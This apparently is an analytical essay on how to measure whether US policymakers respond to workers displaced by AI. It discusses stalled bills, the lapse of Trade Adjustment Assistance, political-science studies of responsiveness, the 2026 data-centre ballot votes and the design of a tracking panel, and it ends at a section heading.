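A House bill by Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar would order a single study of jobs lost and gained because of AI since 2022, due within a year of the law passing. The study would break the figures down by place, industry, occupation, sex and race, according to *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026), from Foushee's office. Age is not on that list, although the clearest gap in the payroll data is among people in their early twenties. One study could provide a baseline but would not show a trend.

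Neither bill would do much for the translator. At a Senate hearing on the Banks bill, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked for a timely measure of new one-person businesses and for employers to record workers' occupations when they report wages (*Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026). The business measure would count new freelancers, but not an established one whose rates had halved.

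## What counts as a policy response

Even with a good poll of displaced workers, a researcher has to decide what counts as a policy response. It could be a member of Congress introducing a bill, Congress passing it, an agency spending money on it, or a laid-off clerk receiving help from it. For American policy on AI and jobs, the researcher's conclusion depends heavily on this choice.

### Many bills and no law

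GovAI counted six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market, mostly by collecting better data and supporting training. Members of Congress have since proposed more expensive measures. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax that would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In September 2026, Sen. Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers that the companies benefiting most from AI would pay into (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

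In October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which would guarantee at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits in every state. It would also pay people displaced by new technology for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain, and create an allowance for people outside the ordinary unemployment system, such as gig workers (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The freelance translator from the previous section might qualify for this allowance.

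None of these nine bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, on job data, had got as far as a subcommittee hearing in July, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*. Blake gave Wyden's bill long odds because Republicans controlled the Senate. Democrats won Congress in November (LeClercq, 2026, *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Wyden would have to reintroduce his. It would have better odds in the Senate, but the Republican president could still veto it.

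An analyst who counts bills can report an active and growing response where one who counts laws reports none. Bills are the weaker measure because a single sympathetic member can introduce one. Suppose that of every 100 proposals popular with displaced workers, 60 become bills and 15 become law, while of every 100 unpopular ones, 30 become bills and 12 become law. If popular means 80 percent support and unpopular means 20 percent, β, the slope of the outcome on support, is 0.50 for bills and 0.05 for laws.

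The absence of a law isn't necessarily neglect, since AI has not yet displaced people on a large scale and Congress may be waiting to see what happens. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues, however, that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify failing to help workers now.

Analysts can also misclassify a law if they rely on its title or bill number. On 3 December the president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). An analyst who searched the year's laws for the word "jobs" would probably record it as help for displaced workers, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) describes it as permitting reform, meaning changes to how the government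 approves projects such as power lines. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) dates from 30 September, but the president signed a House bill of the same name, so anyone following only the Senate bill's number would have recorded a failure.

Policy responses include executive orders as well as laws. In spring 2026, more than 40 unions and other groups sent Congress a letter about AI at work, published as the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The letter criticizes the AI industry for lobbying for a federal law to stop states from regulating AI. Congress repeatedly refused to pass one, which a tracker would score as a win for workers who opposed it. President Trump then issued an executive order to much the same end, which a tracker that counted only laws would miss.

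### A programme that closed without a vote

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the nearest American precedent for helping people displaced by one particular cause. Congress set it up in the 1970s for workers who lose their jobs because of imports or because their work moves abroad, so a clerk replaced by software would not have qualified. It offers training, income support for up to 130 weeks, and a wage supplement for people over 50 who had to take lower-paid work.

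Congress last renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2015, with an expiry date, and then let it lapse. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that the department has investigated no new petitions since 1 July 2022, though it must still serve workers who qualified earlier. Nearly 200,000 workers who had petitioned since the lapse were still waiting in March 2026, according to Rep. Linda Sánchez's *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026). LegiScan's page on her bill, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), showed it still in a House committee in early September.

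| What the analyst counts | What happened | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | A bill to renew the programme in March 2026 | Congress is responding |
| Laws passed | None to renew it | Nothing has changed |
| Money voted | $509m in 2022, $466m in 2023, $29m in 2024, $32m in 2025, $47m in 2026 | Support collapsed in 2024 and has partly recovered |
| Help received | No newly displaced workers admitted since July 2022 | Support for them ended in 2022 |

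Anyone relying on budget figures would have noticed the closure more than a year late, because Congress appropriated nearly as much in the first budget after it as in the one before. Appropriations then rose 48 percent in 2026, although the programme admitted no new workers. Appropriations also differ from spending. Of the $32 million available in 2025, the department sent $14.4 million to the states. It expects to use most of its 2027 request to keep offices able to run the programme, since workers who qualified years ago can still ask for training.

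Gilens's method would record "renew Trade Adjustment Assistance" as a 0, as it would any other failed proposal. But most failed proposals leave people's benefits unchanged, and when this one failed, people lost a benefit they had. A tracker should record the expiry of a benefit as a policy change, even if nobody voted to end it.

The department defends folding these workers into the general training system, partly because people displaced by trade would no longer be treated differently from other displaced workers. That is reasonable, and the clerk might agree. The department also suggests that Workforce Pell, a new federal grant for short training courses, would provide similar income support. That seems optimistic, since the old programme could pay people for two and a half years.

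### Demands that never reach a poll

All these measures start from a proposal that somebody has already made. Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals get considered at all, and the data may contain no sign of a group whose proposals are kept out this way. Gilens's list, for example, omits anything that pollsters didn't ask about.

Agenda control can even make responsiveness seem to rise. Suppose a government considers 50 proposals that 80 percent of displaced workers favour and 50 that 20 percent favour. At first it adopts 42 percent of the popular proposals, or 21, and 18 percent of the others, so β is 0.40. Then it stops responding to the workers' preferences and adopts 18 percent of both kinds. Only nine popular proposals now pass, and β should be zero. But suppose 30 of the popular proposals that fail have so little chance of passing that politicians don't mention them and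 pollsters don't ask about them. The list of polled proposals then contains all 50 of the less popular ones but only 20 popular ones, of which nine, or 45 percent, passed. Measured β is 0.45, higher than when the government was responding to the workers.

The six American bills have gaps of this kind. According to GovAI, a fuller response would include stronger unemployment insurance, policies that can expand as job losses grow, and plans for a drastic change in the labour market. A pollster who took questions from the bills would have asked about data and training, but not about whether displaced workers wanted longer benefits. Asking people what they care about doesn't solve the problem by itself. Blake cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which nearly 80 percent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. That isn't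 a proposal a government can adopt or reject, so it can't go into the regression.

### Three explanations tested in Sweden

Persson (2023), in *Who got what they wanted?*, checked whether agenda control explains why Swedish policy follows the views of rich people more closely than those of poor people. He collected 933 measures of support for specific proposals from surveys between 1956 and 2010, many of them the same question in different years. He then classified 771 transcripts of parliamentary debates by topic and trained a program to classify the other 6,688. Parliament had debated 51 percent of the topics in the year of the survey. Proposals popular with rich people were no more likely to come up in parliament than proposals popular with poor people, whether Persson allowed one year or ten for a debate.

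This is decent evidence that the Swedish parliament doesn't screen out what poorer people want. But the data include only proposals that had already interested a survey researcher, so the test can't detect demands that hadn't. A debate also counts as a response even if every speaker opposed the idea. Persson cites contrary American research by Flavin and Franko (2017), which found that state legislators are less likely to act on an issue when low-income citizens give it priority.

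He next considered whether the rich do better because poorer people ask for more expensive policies. Poorer people do favor costly proposals more, with average support of 57 percent compared with 50 percent among the rich. But the rich still did better among both costly and cost-neutral proposals, which would not happen if cost explained their advantage. The groups did about equally well only on proposals that would save the government money, such as cutting foreign aid.

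Persson thinks the main explanation is status quo bias, the tendency of governments to leave things as they are. Only 13 percent of the proposals became policy while the same government was in office. The adopted proposals were about equally popular with rich and poor. The others, which included a six-hour working day and more generous unemployment insurance, averaged 54 percent support among the poor and 46 percent among the rich.

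In Sweden, as in the thirty countries that Persson and Sundell studied, poorer people's greater support for change can account for much of the gap in congruence between rich and poor. Average support across all proposals was 54 percent at the 10th income percentile and 47 percent at the 90th. If the government had ignored everybody and adopted 13 percent of proposals at random, congruence would still have been about 5 points higher for the rich, and the actual gap was about 6. Greater support for change can't explain why the slope for poor Swedes was close to zero while the slope for the rich was positive. Survey error or the overlap in the two groups' opinions could be part of the explanation.

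Status quo bias helps displaced workers keep a benefit that has no expiry date, but it lets a benefit with an expiry date lapse, as it did with Trade Adjustment Assistance.

Persson also had new coders repeat some of the decisions about which proposals had become policy. Two Swedish doctoral students agreed with the original coding 88 and 86 percent of the time, but a student from another country agreed only 78 percent of the time. If the original and new coders made random mistakes equally often, 88 percent agreement would shrink a straight-line slope by about 13 percent, and 78 percent agreement would shrink it by about 25 percent. A true slope of 0.40 would come out as 0.35 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Switching to less accurate coders halfway through could therefore look like a small loss of responsiveness.

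### Changes and levels

It also matters whether a study measures changes in policy or its level. Elkjær and Iversen found that short-run changes in social spending followed the rich, while long-run levels followed the middle class. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, which Elkjær co-wrote, treats this as a sign that the usual method is biased towards the rich.

A hypothetical country shows how both can be true. Middle-income people always want social spending to be 20 percent of national income. Rich people want 18 percent in good years and 16 percent in bad years, when the deficit is large. The government spends 21 percent in good years and 19 percent in bad years. Spending changes only when the preferences of the rich change, so a researcher who studied only changes would conclude that the rich rule. But if good and bad years are equally common, spending averages 20 percent,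 which is what middle-income people want and 3 points more than the rich want on average.

This is a good warning about studies of changes, but it doesn't establish that the middle class controls policy, since the welfare state may have shaped what the middle class wants. Other researchers using social spending, including Bartels in 2017, found that the rich had outsized influence on it. Persson's results also don't fit well with the idea that the rich have only a short-run advantage, because the slope for affluent Swedes grew as he allowed more years for a proposal to pass. Some of that growth is probably mechanical, since a straight-line slope stays small when nearly every proposal fails, and more proposals pass over time.

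Changes in policy are a better measure for a warning system than levels, which move too slowly. If better-off people's advantage in information stays about the same, it will distort β by a similar amount each year, so it will affect a trend less than a single estimate. The most useful changes to track are probably those in the rules on who qualifies for help, how much they get and for how long. When Trade Adjustment Assistance closed, the rules changed that day, but the closure took more than a year to appear in the budget.

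Total spending is also a flawed alarm because it rises when more people lose their jobs. Suppose a government spends $100 million on 10,000 displaced workers, or $10,000 each. If the number of workers rises to 40,000 and the budget to $200 million, spending has doubled but each worker gets half as much. Tracking spending per displaced person would reveal that fall. This measure can't replace β, because it exists for only a few programmes and estimating β takes hundreds of proposals, but it is a useful check on whether a fall in β is leaving displaced people worse off.

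### When people want something other than a new law

Andrew Taylor, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, doubts that poorer Americans mainly want the policies this research looks for. In a podcast interview about his book *A Tolerance for Inequality* (Grossmann 2026, *Political inequality isn't responsible for economic inequality*), he argues that people on low incomes dislike inequality in the abstract but care more about their own prospects and those of people nearby. He says they want federal money for their area and a representative who will help them deal with government agencies.

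Their representatives seem to act accordingly. Members of the House from poorer districts are more likely to have been born there, to keep their staff in the district and to sit on the committee that allocates federal money. These districts get a disproportionate share of grants and contracts. These members introduce fewer bills but get a larger proportion of them through each stage, so an analyst who counted bills would underrate them. A regression on national proposals does not measure the local work.

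Taylor admits he isn't sure whether these members are responding to their constituents or were like this before they took office. His evidence is also about districts rather than poor people themselves, and a federal contract in a poor district may mostly benefit the contractor. He reports that low-income people often answer "don't know" or contradict themselves in surveys, and he sees this as one reason policymakers struggle to tell what economic policies these people want. These answers are an equally good reason to be cautious about the claim that low-income people prefer local projects.

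The argument may apply only partly to people displaced by AI, who are likely to be better educated than Taylor's poorer voters and to live all over the country. A new bridge won't do much for a laid-off programmer, but help with a late unemployment payment might. But such help also depends on national policy. Sánchez's press release quotes a union president who said nearly 400 Whirlpool workers in Amana, Iowa, were losing their jobs to Mexico. Their representative's staff can chase a missing cheque, but can't enrol them in a programme that stopped taking applicants in 2022.

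## Evidence that does not depend on comparing group opinions

When a factory like Whirlpool's in Amana lays off its workers, a researcher can check whether the local member of Congress votes differently afterwards. Studies of this kind don't rely on estimates of what people want, so correlated opinions and survey error can't distort them. Other researchers have run experiments on legislators, or compared legislators' votes with the public's votes on the same measures.

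### Votes after local job losses

In *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, Feigenbaum and Hall (2015) studied votes in the US House from 1990 to 2010, when Chinese imports hurt some districts badly and barely touched others. Members from badly hit districts voted in a more protectionist direction on trade bills but no differently on all other bills. The imports had no effect on whether incumbents won re-election, whether they faced a primary challenge or which party held the seat. The change in voting was largest where incumbents were most at risk of losing their seats. Feigenbaum and Hall infer that members protected their seats by taking trade positions that suited their districts.

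The causal reading depends on how researchers measure a district's exposure to imports. The usual formula is roughly:

District's exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the district's jobs at the start) × (later national rise in Chinese imports per worker in that industry)

If furniture imports rise by $5,000 for each American furniture worker and no other imports change, a district with 20 percent of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of $1,000 per worker, and a district with 2 percent has an exposure of $100. Neither district caused the rise, so if members of Congress from districts like the first turn against trade deals and those from districts like the second don't, the imports are the most likely reason.

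A housing boom could distort this result because it would raise furniture imports and furniture jobs together. Researchers therefore count only the part of the rise in imports that comes from China's growing capacity to export, which they usually estimate from its sales to other rich countries. Furniture districts may also differ from the rest in ways that distort the result. Many are in the South, which was already moving to the right. But that drift would probably have changed members' votes on many subjects, and their votes on other bills did not change.

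Feigenbaum and Hall's design doesn't show whom members of Congress were responding to. Furniture workers and factory owners both lost from the imports and both had reason to want protection, so this could be coincidental representation, in which workers get what they want only because owners want it too. AI would often put the interests of workers and owners in conflict. A firm that replaces its clerks with software gains from doing so, and its owner will probably lobby against the clerks. Members might do much less for the clerks than they did for furniture workers, and the study's results can't show how much less.

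The protectionist votes did not become policy either. According to *Local Labor Markets and Party Elite* (Hosek and Peritz, 2022), the legislative process quickly sidelines local interests, and the few trade bills that become law make trade freer. Party leaders decide which bills get through. A member could therefore vote for protection and keep the seat while Congress liberalised trade anyway.

Comparing districts also misses any loss of influence that is equal in all of them, just as comparing displaced clerks with employed ones does.

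### New members or changed votes

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2016) studied the same imports but reached a different conclusion about how they affected Congress. It compared House districts in 2002 and 2010, the longest period with unchanged district boundaries after China joined the World Trade Organization. Districts with a larger rise in imports were much less likely to elect a moderate in 2010, even after adjusting for the party that held the seat in 2002, its margin of victory, and its member's voting record. Majority-white districts became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, and districts without a white majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. The change came from the election of new members rather than from sitting members voting differently.

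This is hard to reconcile with Feigenbaum and Hall's findings. Part of the conflict could be explained by conservative Republicans replacing moderate ones without seats changing party, but such replacements should have changed votes on other bills too. Autor and colleagues say the earlier work compares districts with one another and doesn't follow changes over time. The periods also differ, since Feigenbaum and Hall's includes the 1990s, before the steepest rise in imports. The disagreement seems unresolved.

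If Autor and colleagues are right, a district that loses its factories gets a new representative with a whole set of positions, whether or not the laid-off workers wanted all of them. Average effects can also be misleading, because leftward shifts in some districts cancel rightward shifts in others. The direction of the effect may also differ between countries. In France, import shocks moved senators to the left on economic issues, according to the political science website Poliscidata's summary of work by Meyerrose and Watson.

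### Robots, campaign visits and House votes

In *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024) applied the same design to robots. They estimated exposure from 2004 to 2016 in 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. Like Chugunova and colleagues in their study of turnout, they predicted American robot adoption from adoption in Europe.

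Donald Trump made about 0.45 more campaign visits in November 2016 to zones where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, compared with an average of 0.29 visits per zone. The result for October was larger but less certain, and over the whole period from July the difference could be due to chance. Hillary Clinton's visits showed no such pattern. More than half of Trump's visits were to Rust Belt states, several of which were very close that year, so he may have chosen them for their electoral votes. In the passage that Petrova and colleagues quote from his speech in Monessen, Pennsylvania, he blamed lost jobs on globalisation, so even if exposure to robots did attract the visits, the people robots displaced heard about a different cause.

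Across all zones, exposure had no detectable effect on the standard left-right score of House members' votes in 2016. In zones with above-average manufacturing, a one-unit rise in exposure moved the score only about 0.03 to the right on a scale from −1 to 1, and this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Petrova and colleagues write in their introduction that politicians in more exposed areas shifted to the right, which is a stronger claim than their estimates support.

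A general voting score may also miss changes in how legislators vote on a single issue. In Feigenbaum and Hall's study, only votes on trade changed, and a score that summarises hundreds of votes would have shown almost none of that. Robots have no obvious equivalent of a trade bill, because Congress doesn't vote on whether a car plant may buy them. Balcázar did find an effect using a narrower set of votes, the ones the AFL-CIO uses to score legislators.

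### Carrying the design over to AI

No study published by early December 2026 appears to relate legislators' votes to how exposed their districts are to AI. The closest, *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025), is about voters. It measured how much of each US county's demand for labour came from vacancies for AI jobs, and treated ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as an outside shock. Where this measure rose by one standard deviation, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 3.4 percentage points relative to other counties between 2020 and 2024.

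They think that moderate voters were rewarding the party in the White House for a good local economy, and that AI jobs were attracting educated people who lean to the left. That is plausible, but the effect is surprisingly large given that one standard deviation is only about a 0.1 percent rise in the share of AI vacancies. The effect also comes from AI creating jobs rather than displacing workers.

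Another measure gives gloomier results. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* combines each industry's adoption of AI with local employment in that industry, and estimates that exposure reduced employment in American commuting zones from 2000 to 2020. Researchers studying legislators would have to know whether their measure of exposure captures job losses or AI hiring. If members from a highly exposed district vote against regulating AI, they may be ignoring displaced clerks, or they may represent a place where AI companies are hiring.

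The formula can easily be adapted to AI by replacing industries with occupations, and imports with the growth of AI use in each occupation. But exposure to AI varies too little from place to place to suit this test, whereas factory closures hit some towns very hard and spared others. Muro and colleagues estimate exposure at 13 to 17 percent in the most exposed states, such as Massachusetts and New York, and 10 to 11 percent in the least exposed, such as Mississippi and Wyoming. Halving the spread of exposure across districts doubles the standard error of the slope, which reduces precision as much as losing three quarters of the 435 House districts.

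The most exposed places are mostly cities that vote Democratic, so simply comparing members by exposure would largely compare Democrats with Republicans. Many of these seats are also safe. Since Feigenbaum and Hall found the largest response among threatened incumbents, members from San Francisco or Manhattan might respond little to displaced workers, even if members in closer seats would respond a lot. Muro and colleagues also score counties by the jobs located there, but many of the clerks who work in Manhattan vote in New Jersey. District boundaries are unstable too, since Texas, California and several other states redrew theirs between the 2024 and 2026 elections.

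Some evidence about jobs more like those exposed to AI is encouraging. *Agricultural Comparative Advantage and Legislators Support for Trade Agreements* cites work by Owen, who found that legislators were more likely to oppose trade agreements if their districts had many jobs that employers could move abroad, many of them in offices.

The analyst would also need votes on AI that divide the House. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* mentions votes of 99–1 and 409–2 on AI measures, but these show almost no differences between members to explain. The AFL-CIO lists a closer House vote, 218 to 214, on an amendment that it describes as a ban on state and local AI laws. That vote probably followed party lines, though. If so, a district's exposure to AI could have affected the vote only by changing who won the seat.

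### Telling legislators what people want

Experiments avoid the problem of where people live, because researchers randomly choose which legislators get the treatment. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They then sent the results for each district to a random half of the legislators. Those legislators were much more likely than the other half to vote in line with their constituents.

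Apart from chance, the two halves differed only by the letter, so something about knowing the figures must have changed the votes. This matters for displaced workers because β can be low for a group either because legislators don't know what it wants or because they don't care. Legislators can easily be unaware of what a group wants when it is scattered and makes up 2 percent of adults. An analyst could send some legislators their whole district's opinion and others the opinion of displaced workers alone, then compare their votes where the two opinions differ.

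That would need a much larger survey. New Mexico's House has 70 districts, so surveying 10,690 people would reach about 150 in each, of whom about three would be displaced workers. The state also has only 112 legislators, and comparing two groups of 56 gives a margin of error of up to 19 points, which is small enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one.

Legislators also talk to each other. If informed legislators passed the figures on, the uninformed half would have responded too, and the comparison would understate the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment to allow for this. He later corrected an error in the analysis and concluded that the experiment was too small to detect such sharing.

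Even a large, well-run version would show what legislators do when someone gives them the figures, not what they normally do. It could explain a fall in β, but a tracker would need another way to detect the fall.

### Writing to legislators

Audit studies, which count officials' replies to constituents, are much more precise. For displaced workers, a researcher might send every state legislator the same request for help with a late unemployment payment, with half of the messages saying the sender lost a job to software and half saying the job was lost to a factory move. With 6,000 legislators, as in the earlier study of men's and women's replies, and a reply rate of about 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points. Repeating the study every two years could reveal a modest decline within a few years, while a test of β would need decades. However, the study would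 measure service to constituents, which can change differently from policy.

AI now complicates these studies. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* estimates that AI largely wrote about 3 percent of floor speeches in the current Congress and 26 percent of extensions of remarks, the written additions to the record that members use for things like congratulations. Letters to constituents are probably more like extensions of remarks than floor speeches.

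Suppose staff answer 60 percent of letters from workers whose factory moved and 50 percent of letters from workers replaced by software. The office then buys a program that answers 90 percent of the letters staff leave unanswered, which raises the reply rates to 96 and 95 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, about the smallest that 6,000 letters could detect, although the staff are as biased as before. A researcher who measured whether anyone in the office called the unemployment agency would still find the bias, but calls about made-up cases would waste the agency's time.

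AI can also write letters to the office. If it multiplies the mail by five and staff answer no more letters than before, the reply rates fall from 60 percent for other people and 50 percent for displaced workers to 12 and 10 percent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. Here the researcher should compare ratios, as with deadlock, since displaced workers still get five replies for every six that the others get. The researcher's own thousands of near-identical emails may also look machine-written, and if a filter deletes them, the reply rate will reflect the filtering rather than how staff respond.

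### When legislators and voters decide the same question

Ballot measures record voters' opinions without a poll. Brunner, Ross and Washington (2011), in *Does Less Income Mean Less Representation?*, found 77 occasions between 1991 and 2008 when California's legislators and voters decided the same question. The subjects included the minimum wage, the top rate of income tax and employers' duty to provide health cover. They divided the neighbourhoods in each legislator's district into thirds by average household income and recorded which side won in each third. About 150,000 people voted on each measure in a typical lower-house district, so sampling error is negligible.

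| Legislators | Voted with the poorest third | Voted with the richest third | Effect of the poorest third's majority | Effect of the richest third's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77% | 75% | 32 points | 26 points |
| Democrats | 79% | 74% | 40 points | 12 points |
| Republicans | 74% | 77% | 20 points | 36 points |

The last two columns are slopes from a joint regression. A Democratic legislator was 40 points more likely to take the liberal side if the district's poorest third did, and 12 points more likely if its richest third did. Republican legislators' positions were more strongly associated with those of the richest third. In both parties, the difference between the two income groups shrank substantially after Brunner and colleagues adjusted for the views of each party's voters. They conclude that people are less represented when their legislator belongs to the other party,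 not because they are poor.

This design removes survey error, but the groups' opinions are still correlated. The majority positions of the poorest and richest thirds correlated at 0.81, so a 28-point difference between the two slopes for Democrats became only a 5-point difference in how often each group got its way.

The measures aren't a fair sample of what people want either. In 56 of the 77 cases the law required the public vote, mostly because a constitutional amendment or bond issue needs two thirds of both houses and then a majority of voters. Proposals the legislature killed are therefore scarce. The legislature also voted first in 74 cases, so voters could have copied their representatives. Brunner and colleagues doubt they did, because in a 2006 survey people were right only 49 percent of the time about how their US senators had voted on six prominent issues.

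The method would be difficult to use for displaced workers because ballots are secret. An analyst could sort neighbourhoods by occupation instead of income, but the differences in their results could be small. If exposed workers are 30 percent of voters in one neighbourhood and 10 percent in another, and their support for a measure is 20 points higher than everyone else's, the two results will differ by only 4 points. Differences in residents' income or age could easily produce a gap that size. The method also counts only people who vote.

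### The data centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. They favoured limits in 40 (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio.

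As in California, some local votes in 2026 can be compared with a local government's decision on the same question. In Augusta Township, Michigan, the board approved rezoning for a billion-dollar data centre, and about 90 percent of voters chose to overturn the decision, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, the council rezoned four parcels near a proposed Amazon site (WCPO, *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site*). In November, roughly 80 percent of voters rejected the rezoning of four parcels, probably the same ones, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. In Monterey Park, California, the council had already banned data centres when 86 percent of voters did the same, according to Governing.

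How often councils and voters agree is a poor measure of responsiveness, because disagreement is often the reason for the vote. In Augusta Township, residents collected signatures because they objected to the board's decision to allow a rezoning, and they would not have done so if the board had refused it. Councils can also try to keep a question off the ballot. In Trenton, Ohio, the council declined to certify a petition for a data-centre ban, and the state's Supreme Court ordered a vote (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). Trenton's voters approved a limit of 25 megawatts on new data centres by 80 to 20 (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

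The nine advisory measures, most of them in Illinois, are more promising because councils can still ignore the results, and a researcher could track what each council does. But voters opposed data centres in all nine, so a council that follows its voters would look the same as one that never wanted a data centre. To tell them apart, a researcher would need some towns that voted in favour.

The votes also have little to do with lost work. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility bills and pollution. Vote totals don't distinguish a laid-off clerk who supports a ban out of anger at AI companies from a neighbour worried about the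 water supply. Many of the measures were also in small towns, while workers exposed to AI are concentrated in big cities.

The votes might be more useful as a shock to politicians than as a record of opinion. Residents of Augusta Township have petitioned to recall all seven members of the board. An analyst could check whether nearby boards become less willing to approve data centres after seeing the petitions, much as Feigenbaum and Hall checked whether threatened incumbents changed their votes on trade. This would test whether politicians respond to people who live near data centres, few of whom have lost work to AI.

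## What a valid tracking system would require

Experiments on legislators and studies of local job losses can help explain a change in β, but they don't track β for displaced workers from year to year. A system that does would need to meet seven requirements, which would prevent most of the mistakes that undermined earlier research. They cover who belongs to each group, how to poll its members, which proposals to ask about, how to record what governments do, how to test the model, how to allow for survey error, and when to raise an alarm.

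### Groups fixed by earlier occupation

An analyst should classify people by the occupation they had on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2027, and keep them in that group whatever happens next. A clerk who loses her job in 2028 and moves to a warehouse then stays in the tracker as a displaced clerk.

The comparison group should be people who still have their work and who, before the layoffs, were similar to the displaced workers in income, education, party and region. Without such a group, a change in the governing party or a legislative deadlock could be mistaken for neglect of displaced workers. If a programmer earning $140,000 is laid off and ends up on $50,000, comparing her with people who earn $50,000 now would hide any influence she lost by becoming poorer, because they never had that influence.

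All this means enrolling people before they lose their jobs, and few of those enrolled will lose them. From 2023 to 2025, 7.4 million American workers were displaced for any reason, about 4.6 percent of those in work. At that rate, about 900 of 20,000 exposed workers enrolled today would be displaced within three years. The analyst could add more displaced people from unemployment-benefit records, but wouldn't know what they had wanted from policy before they lost their jobs.

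Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) could help in choosing which occupations to enrol workers from. It reports that the shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations persists after adjusting for interest rates and remote work, but it cites studies that disagree about the cause. One found that junior jobs declined sharply in firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. Another, on Denmark, found that the changes within firms were unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The analyst therefore can't assume that AI caused any particular job loss, and should enrol all displaced workers and record the reason each one gives.

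### A large, verified panel

The panel needs answers from about 1,000 displaced workers on every proposal. An ordinary poll includes roughly 20, and with so few, noise can shrink the estimated slope relating policy to their preferences to about a quarter of its true value. Enns also recommends surveying specific groups directly, as researchers have done with small-business owners.

If a year's list has 250 proposals, each proposal needs 1,000 answers from each group, and each member answers 80 questions a year, the panel needs 3,125 displaced workers and as many people in the comparison group. Random polling would have to reach about 156,000 adults to find that many displaced workers, so the practical way to recruit them is through benefit records and letters. Checking people against those records would also keep out AI agents that pose as displaced workers. The number of answers per proposal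 should stay at 1,000 as displacement spreads, because collecting more would improve the measurement, which could raise the slope and hide a real decline in responsiveness.

All groups should answer the same questions in the same weeks, so that the effect of news between polls isn't mistaken for a difference between groups. A loaded question will still push every group's answers the same way. Gilens measured this effect by comparing answers to two versions of each question in old polls, where news could also explain the differences. To rule out news, the analyst can give each version to a random half of each group in the same week. The two versions must describe the same policy, unlike the pair about privacy penalties that Enns criticised.

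### A list of proposals written in advance

The analyst should write the list of proposals before governments act on them. Barabas (2016) found that responsiveness looks different depending on whether researchers start with survey questions or with the legislature's agenda. He warned that scholars might miss future changes because polls often leave out real policy options. The list should therefore draw on surveys, the legislature's agenda, and displaced workers. Each year the panel could ask its members what they want governments to do, and staff could turn the most common answers into proposals.

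This is the main protection against agenda control. In the earlier example, β would have been zero instead of 0.45 if the list had kept the 30 vanished proposals.

Members should also say which proposals matter most to them. *Who Leads?*, a study of whether legislators or the public set the agenda, quotes the political scientists Jones and Baumgartner, who asked how representative a law is if it matches public opinion on a minor issue while the government ignores the major ones. A state that adopted eight small proposals popular with displaced workers but refused them longer unemployment benefits could still have a steep β.

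The list also needs many proposals on which the groups disagree. Suppose half of it concerned AI, and displaced workers' support for that half was 28 points higher than everyone else's, the gap between the most and least worried Spaniards. The two groups' support would then correlate at 0.79 instead of 0.94. At 0.79, 500 proposals would separate the groups' influence about as well as 189 proposals on which their opinions were unrelated. At 0.94, 500 proposals would be equivalent to about 58.

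But AI proposals may also fail more often because companies lobby against them. If all the disagreements were about AI, a regression couldn't tell neglect of displaced workers from successful lobbying. The list therefore needs some AI proposals that the groups agree on, such as training, and some proposals on other subjects that they disagree on. The analyst should also record where the main lobbies stand on each proposal.

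Every proposal should stay in the regression, including those on which the groups agree. Discarding the latter led to Simpson's paradox in Gilens's data, and Enns advises anyone who discards them to show that the paradox isn't responsible for the results.

### A graded record of outcomes

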